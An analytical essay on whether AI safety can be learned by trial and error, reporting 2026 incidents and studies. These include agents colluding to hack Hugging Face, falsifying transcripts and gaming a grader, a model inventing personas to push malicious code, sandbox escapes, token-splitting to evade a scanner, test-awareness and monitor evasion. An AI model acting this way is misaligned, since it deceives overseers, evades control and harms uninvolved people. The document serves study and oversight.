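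Researchers who see a fall in bad behaviour may therefore not know why it happened. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines researchers who change how they train an AI and then catch it deceiving them less often. The AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France and seemed unusually clean while running an elaborate doping programme. An AI that is honest only when it might get caught would still be useful if people could catch it often enough, but they would have to maintain that ability permanently.

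Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Manufacturers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and a fault that gets through usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. Even cars can behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed its engines to switch on their full emissions controls only in the laboratory, and on the road they produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test the cars on real roads and understand the software that detected the test. People can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does, and they understand its inner workings much less well. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him and found out what they really thought of him only after they had it.

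Trial and error also fails when people don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly and its design spreads around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

An AI might volunteer the warning, but people would have to recognize that it was true. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy pour water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and he could test the powder only by mixing explosives at home on the instructions of someone he may not trust.

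Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed what years of exposure did to people. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Trial and error did work in the end, so the example supports both the claim and Wentworth's objection to it. But people had about a century to fix the problem, and lead didn't become harder to control in that time.

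Finally, people may get what they measure instead of what they want. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and see which works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because a change in his opinion doesn't show that he is right. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. For a while, people notice such tricks and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, this may become too hard for people, who then have to rely on measures of how well the measures are working.

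Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that any of this makes trial and error hopeless. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) imagines a model that can run as thousands of copies, each about as capable as a very clever person. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down and tells them about its own faults. The training is imperfect, but the developers are extremely careful, can read much of the model's reasoning, and have no competitors. Harms asks whether they could work their way from there to a fully corrigible superintelligence.

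Harms guesses that a jump in capability would ruin the project with probability 25 percent, deception with probability 50 percent, and confusion about what corrigibility really is with probability 70 percent. If these are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11 percent.

He offers this as thinking out loud rather than a conclusion. It is enough to answer Wentworth, who is certain that the method must fail, but it should not much reassure anyone relying on experience, because a sympathetic writer estimated these odds for a team far more careful than any real company in a race is likely to be. The total also depends heavily on his guess for each danger. If each had a 10 percent chance of ruining the project, the project would succeed 73 percent of the time.

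### Bacteria, mice and the next generation

How well lessons carry over may depend on which systems researchers study. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares a slowdown at that stage to experimenting on bacteria in the hope of understanding human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

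If Amodei is right, the AI models of 2023 were a poor guide to those of 2026. Someone who watched chatbots in 2023 might have correctly concluded that AI didn't attack other people's computers on its own initiative. By September 2026, Amodei was describing a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack.

Whether lessons from current models will carry over to the next generation depends on why older models were a poor guide to current ones. Older models may have lacked the abilities that make misalignment dangerous, while current models have them. In that case, AI has crossed the important threshold. Later models will differ from today's mainly in degree, and researchers can study deception in a system that is able to deceive. But there may be more thresholds ahead. A future model might almost never mistake a test for a real opportunity, or might coordinate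 with its copies in ways that no monitor recognises. Researchers can't observe how a model uses such abilities until a model has them.

In 2022, Karnofsky compared studying AI too weak to deceive anyone to testing human medicines only on mice. He expected a further problem even after AI reaches roughly human ability. Nobody has met anything vastly more capable than people, so he likened preparing for such AI to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. On this view, today's models may have solved the first problem without helping much with the second.

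The speed of progress matters too. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. MacAskill's best guess in 2025 was that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will take one year. At that rate, models could improve as much in seven to twelve months as they did from 2023 to 2026.

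Faults found in weak models should carry over to stronger ones more reliably than clean results. A training method that rewards a weak model for hiding its mistakes will probably reward a strong one for the same thing, but a weak model that deceives nobody may just be bad at deception. Techniques can also outlast the models they were developed on. Developers still train AI on human feedback, a method researchers first worked out on far weaker systems, so Amodei's comparison to bacteria probably somewhat understates how much carries over.

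Practical skill may be the most durable lesson. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who works on controlling AI that might be misaligned, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about how different the world may be when superintelligence arrives. He calls this a big hole in their argument. If quite capable AI is available for some time before then, he argues, researchers may be far more experienced at getting AI to do useful work. This is close to the modest version of the claim, and it seems right. The skill matters most if people can use the AI they know to help them with later, unfamiliar AI.

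### Using each generation to align the next

MacAskill thinks that whether humans can align a superintelligence is the wrong question, because they would have help from weaker AIs. First, people have to align or control an AI slightly below human level. Then they and that AI have to align a human-level AI, and all of them together work on the next one. Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, extends this argument to superintelligences. No human could check the work of a superintelligence building a shell of solar collectors around a star, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. People need to align only the first system in the chain themselves, and that system doesn't have to be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate.

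If this works, each lesson has to carry over by only one step, rather than all the way from today's AI to superintelligence, because a more capable researcher learns new lessons after each step.

The plan depends on whether anyone can tell good alignment research from bad. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no human could have found, but nobody has a similar way to check that a model is aligned. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests starting with experimental work. AIs could run large numbers of experiments on how to detect deception or how training in one situation affects behaviour in another. The results would help people evaluate the more theoretical work, where good and bad answers are harder to tell apart. Carlsmith adds that if the AIs might be scheming, people have to guard against sabotage as well as honest mistakes.

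Bensinger predicts that AI asked to solve alignment will be stumped, produce work that visibly leads nowhere, be confidently wrong, or understand that helping is against its interests. He thinks an AI that can't notice the conflict between its own aims and human ones probably isn't smart enough to solve the problem. That may be true of the deepest theoretical questions, but it is less convincing for the experiments Carlsmith has in mind, which consist of many smaller jobs that people can often check.

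Errors could build up along the chain even if no AI means any harm. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number measured how far each generation's aims were from what people intended. Each generation adds one unit of new error and passes on a share k of the error it inherited:

error in the next generation = k × error in this one + 1.

If each AI finds and repairs some of the flaws in the work it builds on, k is below 1. If it builds on those flaws and makes them worse, k is above 1. Starting from zero error, the totals are:

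| Share passed on (k) | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

When k is 0.8, the error never exceeds 5, however long the chain. The error looks quite similar for the first few generations when k is 1.2, and those are the ones people can check themselves, but after that it grows without limit.

Harms and Wentworth disagree about something close to the value of k. Harms expects a roughly corrigible AI to spend much of its effort searching its own mind for flaws and reporting them, so that small errors shrink. Wentworth answers that training can reward an AI only for what people see, so it can select for reports that sound like the result of an honest search, and these may be easier to produce than the search itself. Harms compares this objection to doubting that a student understands algebra after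 the student has passed every test you can devise. Each test provides some evidence, and people can also look at an AI's internal activity, at least crudely. Wentworth thinks such evidence usually reflects something other than what people suppose, and that they would often do better to ignore it. That seems too strong, because an examiner learns something when a student fails a new kind of test. But the objection is serious for later generations of AI, when the examiner is also an AI and may have learned from the same flawed reports.

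Developers can also check each new model before it joins the chain. Researchers at Anthropic described a plan for this in 2025. Developers would audit a model in several ways during training. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for the cause, rewind the training and try again until the model seemed well aligned. If it kept failing in the same way, they would change plans.

Repeating the training helps only if the attempts improve. Suppose half of all training runs produce an aligned model, 40 percent produce a misaligned one that the audits catch, and 10 percent produce a misaligned one that they miss. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with a misaligned model 10 times out of 60, or about 17 percent of the time. If alignment is harder and only a tenth of runs succeed, with 80 percent caught and 10 percent missed, the figure rises to 50 percent,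 even though the audits catch eight out of nine misaligned models. Finding the cause of each failure is therefore the most important step, because it can raise the share of runs that produce an aligned model. A developer who only reruns the training until the audits find nothing would be repeating the mistake of Wentworth's software executive, even with better monitoring.

An AI that deliberately sabotaged alignment research would be worse than one that made honest errors, because it could pass its own aims to every later generation of AI. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is fairly optimistic, estimating that alignment will take more work than making steam engines safe but probably less than the Apollo programme. It still recommends watching AI assistants especially closely when they write code for alignment research, because researchers have shown that misaligned models can withhold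 effort on that kind of work or sabotage it.

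## Has experience made recent AI models safer?

By the autumn of 2026, AI developers had spent several years watching their models misbehave and trying to correct them. If that experience makes AI safer, newer models should behave better than older ones in the same test.

Newer AI models were clearly safer in at least one test. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each one used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did this in 39 percent of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did it in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, released between the two, had already reached 3.3 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5.

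Training can also improve a single model before its release. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes versions of the model that took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide having done so. All the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. Anthropic had tested those versions extensively in-house and shared them with some outside users, which is roughly how gradual deployment is meant to work.

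Safeguards against misuse have improved too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its staff take to find a universal jailbreak. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. The staff still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

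But newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. When AISI tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview did so at about twice the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

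OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, which suggests that training had not removed the tendency.

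AISI's analysis of cheating in its hacking tests may explain this unevenness. Every model cheated some of the time, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. This gives some support to the modest version of the claim, since developers can make a more capable model behave better, but they can also lose that improvement when they change the training.

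### Better behaviour or better test-spotting?

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test, and recent models recognise tests more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when it tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and then ignore the suspicion, so Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with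 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Suspecting a test might make a model behave better, or might lead it to do something harmful because it thinks nothing is real.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it after telling them, in one extra line at the top of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the extra line, Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed,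 falling from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the sandbox result. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 percent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, as it did in AISI's evaluation. Let r be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and let a be the fraction of that rate that remains when it does suspect a test. The measured rate is then

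0.04 × r + 0.96 × a × r = 3.1 percent.

| When it suspects a test, the model misbehaves | Rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| Just as often (a = 1) | 3.1% |
| A fifth as often (a = 0.2) | 13% |
| Never (a = 0) | 78% |

These figures come from different tests, so they are only an illustration. In the middle row, the newer model's true rate is four times its measured rate but still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. In the bottom row, there may have been no improvement. Mythos 5 probably also suspected it was being tested in some cases, which would put its true rate above 39 percent and make the newer model compare slightly better. Until someone measures a, nobody can say how much of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent would carry over to real work.

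In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in these models is low. This view is reasonable because a model can be fairly safe to use today even if its developer can't explain its test scores. The same view would be much harder to defend for a model that ran a power grid.

Developers could worry less about tests if they could watch models closely in real use. They usually do this by having a second AI read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to weaken, and then tracked whether it did. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

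One of these is that models need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan the model didn't need to write down. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

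AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

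AISI's result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1 percent because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic counted how often a model went outside its limits without being asked, while AISI asked the model to do so and measured how well it avoided detection. A model can become less inclined to misbehave and also harder to catch when it does. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of the same combination. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model more often seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

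### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being asked to, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

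OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, the flag. Agents were told that any other method would count as a failure, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased and very persistent research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

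OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and discovered that they could leave messages there. According to OpenAI, agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On June 26 agents also gained full administrator access to the store.

OpenAI began a security investigation only after the agents used the store so heavily that it broke down on July 4. The company then paused some evaluations and worked on the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, and on July 7 it approved a restart. By the afternoon of July 8, agents were exchanging messages again.

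That night an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas, which started what became the main message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. One of them had already suggested how to work out any flag from public information, without breaking into anything.

This would have been enough for a perfect score. OpenAI was not using a grader that checked how the agents had obtained their flags. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed there was one, so they put several days of work into deceiving it.

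An agent with a large computing budget took charge of much of this work and gave assignments to hundreds of others, who often delegated parts of them. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to volunteer.

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the grader worked. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read private data on the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own programs on them. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined in. Altogether about 1,200 agents used the board, where they sent more than 70,000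 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help everyone on the board to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help peers. At least one agent refused, describing what another agent was doing as malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the passage in which it refused.

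Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI later said that its agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems had continued after July 13.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the grader worked. If the agents had only been after the answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough, but agents trying to satisfy a grader by any available means will look for a way around that protection.

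The incident was reassuring in some ways. The agents showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake, and they wrote their plans down in plain words. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it was the kind of warning shot that the claim relies on. However, Amodei reasonably concludes that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. The fault also existed in a very advanced model, after years of experience.

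The agents' attempts to falsify records are more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from incidents like this. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7 percent replaced some entries with false ones. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test intended to fool the grader rather than people, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

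The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI, because they had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. This was one of the two models that had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the agreement did not let them investigate the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. One commenter on their report wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

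### The Medicare portal and other cases

The Hugging Face attack was unusual mainly in its size. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, before the attack. In two later cases, which ABC News reported in October, agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring.

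The case with the largest political effect occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A failure like this is survivable, but for three months neither the Australian government nor other operators of public databases could learn from it.

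Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as serious as these four.

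Few industries could examine their past as thoroughly as this search did. The search also showed that an AI incident can go unnoticed in a company's records for seven months. An outside party's request for documents helped uncover the fourth case, which is a reason to give outsiders access.

### AISI's test and its replays

AISI's own experience is especially instructive because its job is to find such problems safely. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.

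In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and looked for a way in through public software. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When an outside developer pointed out the danger, Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

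AISI noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through a network that hides where data comes from. It stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the incident partly to a lack of monitoring of the test as it ran. It also says that the open internet connection had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that AISI had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable. In this case experience made people less careful, because the safe record of weaker agents supported a decision that was wrong for stronger ones.

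Faulty instructions also contributed. In some runs, they barred the agent from a network it needed, which made the challenge seem impossible to solve properly. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this fault. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

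*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests the defence that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. The researchers replayed the situation in simulated copies of the original test and built 100 other scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack an unconnected person through their software. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Stating outright that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to AISI (2026).

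These results weaken the defence considerably. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it misunderstood the situation, correct information should have made it attack less often. The belief that nothing was real looks more like an excuse the model produced while working to finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output states that the situation is simulated.

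Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the replays, and they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Anthropic thinks its improved training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the models attacked less because they had recognised a test. Both effects could be real, and the replays alone can't separate them.

### Did anyone act on the warnings?

The strongest evidence that developers learned from these incidents is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Shelving the model put OpenAI at a disadvantage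 against its close competitors. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its alignment scores were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, so the decision seems to have kept a worse model out of public use without producing a much better one. That still supports the claim, since the fourth condition requires people to act on what they learn even when it costs them money.

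AISI acted too, pausing its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring of agents as they work, and changed how it designs the tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the paused tests.

On the other hand, the fault behind the Hugging Face attack was about as well known as any in AI. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI that played a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points and assumed that it would try to win the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

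Ten years later, OpenAI's agents were again pursuing a score instead of what the score was supposed to measure. Researchers had studied the problem continuously in between and corrected a great many individual cases. But correcting a case doesn't necessarily remove its cause, as OpenAI's response in early July shows. OpenAI erased the messages and repaired one flaw, a fix that lasted about two days. Isolating the agents properly would have removed that particular opportunity, but neither measure would have changed the agents' readiness to cheat when a task could not be done honestly.

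OpenAI could also have removed the impossible tasks. That would have improved the benchmark, but real work includes impossible tasks too. During a heatwave, an AI grid controller may be asked to keep every town supplied when there isn't enough power. Its owners need it to report that it can't, rather than make the meters show that it has. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

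Developers can't remove the cause without knowing what it is. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones. In METR's own study of the Hugging Face attack, investigators learned what the agents were trying to do by reading their reasoning, but did not have permission to examine how the training had made them that way.

Developers also need to check that cheating becomes rarer even on tasks that they did not have in mind when they trained the model and that the model has no reason to see as a trap. On peralice's set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem, but a closer look at the runs showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use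 slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. It also exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overstates its results and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

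## Can failsafes stop an AI system that goes wrong?

An AI agent that sometimes cheats may still be safe enough to use if people can stop it in time. OpenAI had to stop one on September 20, 2026, when an agent in training reached the internet from a sandbox meant to keep it offline. While trying to answer a research question, the agent found a gap in how the sandbox filtered DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

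*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

This agent was only asking a chatbot for help, but one that was copying itself or attacking a power company could have done a great deal in two and a half hours.

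### What each kind of failsafe needs

A failsafe can stop a system, limit what it can reach, undo what it has done, or hand its work to something simpler. Here is how each might look on a power grid run by an AI controller.

| What the failsafe does | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the system | An operator disconnects the controller | Quick detection, authority to act, and a grid that stays up without the controller |
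| Limits its access | The controller can open switches but can't change meter readings | Knowledge of every route to the things that are off limits |
| Undoes its actions | Engineers restore last week's settings | A saved copy, and effects that people can reverse |
| Hands over to a simpler system | Old software takes over when the forecast and the meters disagree | Old software that still works, and a handover early enough for it to cope |

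Stopping an AI system requires several steps to work in a row. In September, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but failed at the last step. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for that step, which can halt the output of any model on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts the models if it breaks down itself.

If staff had ordered a 35-second stop as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been offline about 16 minutes after its first query, instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have passed before staff acknowledged the alert, and a faster switch can't shorten that delay.

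Someone also needs the authority to order a stop. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Stan reports that a bill from Senator John Kennedy would let the companies control the switch, but that another senator blocked it in September. The same month, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The checks may matter most, because a switch that nobody tests can fail just as OpenAI's automatic stop did.

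Large models often run across many data centres, and engineers design these systems to keep running when one data centre fails. The developer may not control all of the data centres. Control Room covers OpenAI's own research computers, so it can't reach stolen models or models that anyone can download. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that people must still be able to deactivate AI that runs on personal devices and other hardware outside central data centres. It suggested remote monitoring and secure containment but did not describe a working design.

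Limits on access can prevent harm before anyone notices a problem. But developers have to find every way out before the agent does, and more persistent agents search for longer. In one evaluation, OpenAI told a model built for long tasks to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up.

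In another case, a scanner blocked the same model when it tried to use an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Even if a developer had watched earlier models stop at such barriers, that record would have been poor evidence that this model would stop too.

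People can undo an action only if they can still reach its effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people competing on the benchmark had already read it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited its method, and one entry that built on it came from a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The spread of this method was harmless and even useful, but deleting the post would have been just as ineffective if it had described how to make a weapon.

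In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha set out a design in which a complex controller does the work while a simple one, which engineers understand thoroughly, stands by. The simple controller must take over before conditions become too bad for it to recover. Suppose the grid's old software can handle a power shortfall of up to 500 megawatts, the shortfall is growing by 50 megawatts a minute, and the handover takes two minutes. The handover has to start before the shortfall reaches 400 megawatts. If ten years of new wind farms have reduced the old software's limit to 300 megawatts, the handover has to start before the shortfall reaches 200. Engineers will know that the limit has fallen only if they keep testing the old software.

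Even a supposedly safe action can be the wrong one. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software made it pull over after a collision, which is usually sensible.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic failsafes for almost four decades. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Many big investors were using computer models to follow a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling more as prices fell. Orders arrived faster than the exchanges could process them, so people were trading without knowing the current prices. A presidential commission recommended pausing trading in such a crash, and American exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts in 1988.

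Trading halts avoid many of the difficulties of stopping an AI system. A falling index is easy to detect, computers can halt trading at once, and the exchanges have clear authority to close. Closing the market for a few minutes is also fairly safe, although people who urgently need cash can't get it by selling shares.

Even so, exchanges needed several attempts to get the rules right. The 1988 rules halted trading if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12 percent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5 percent. On October 27 the Dow fell that far, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which set off a second halt and closed the market early. The exchanges then replaced the point thresholds with percentages.

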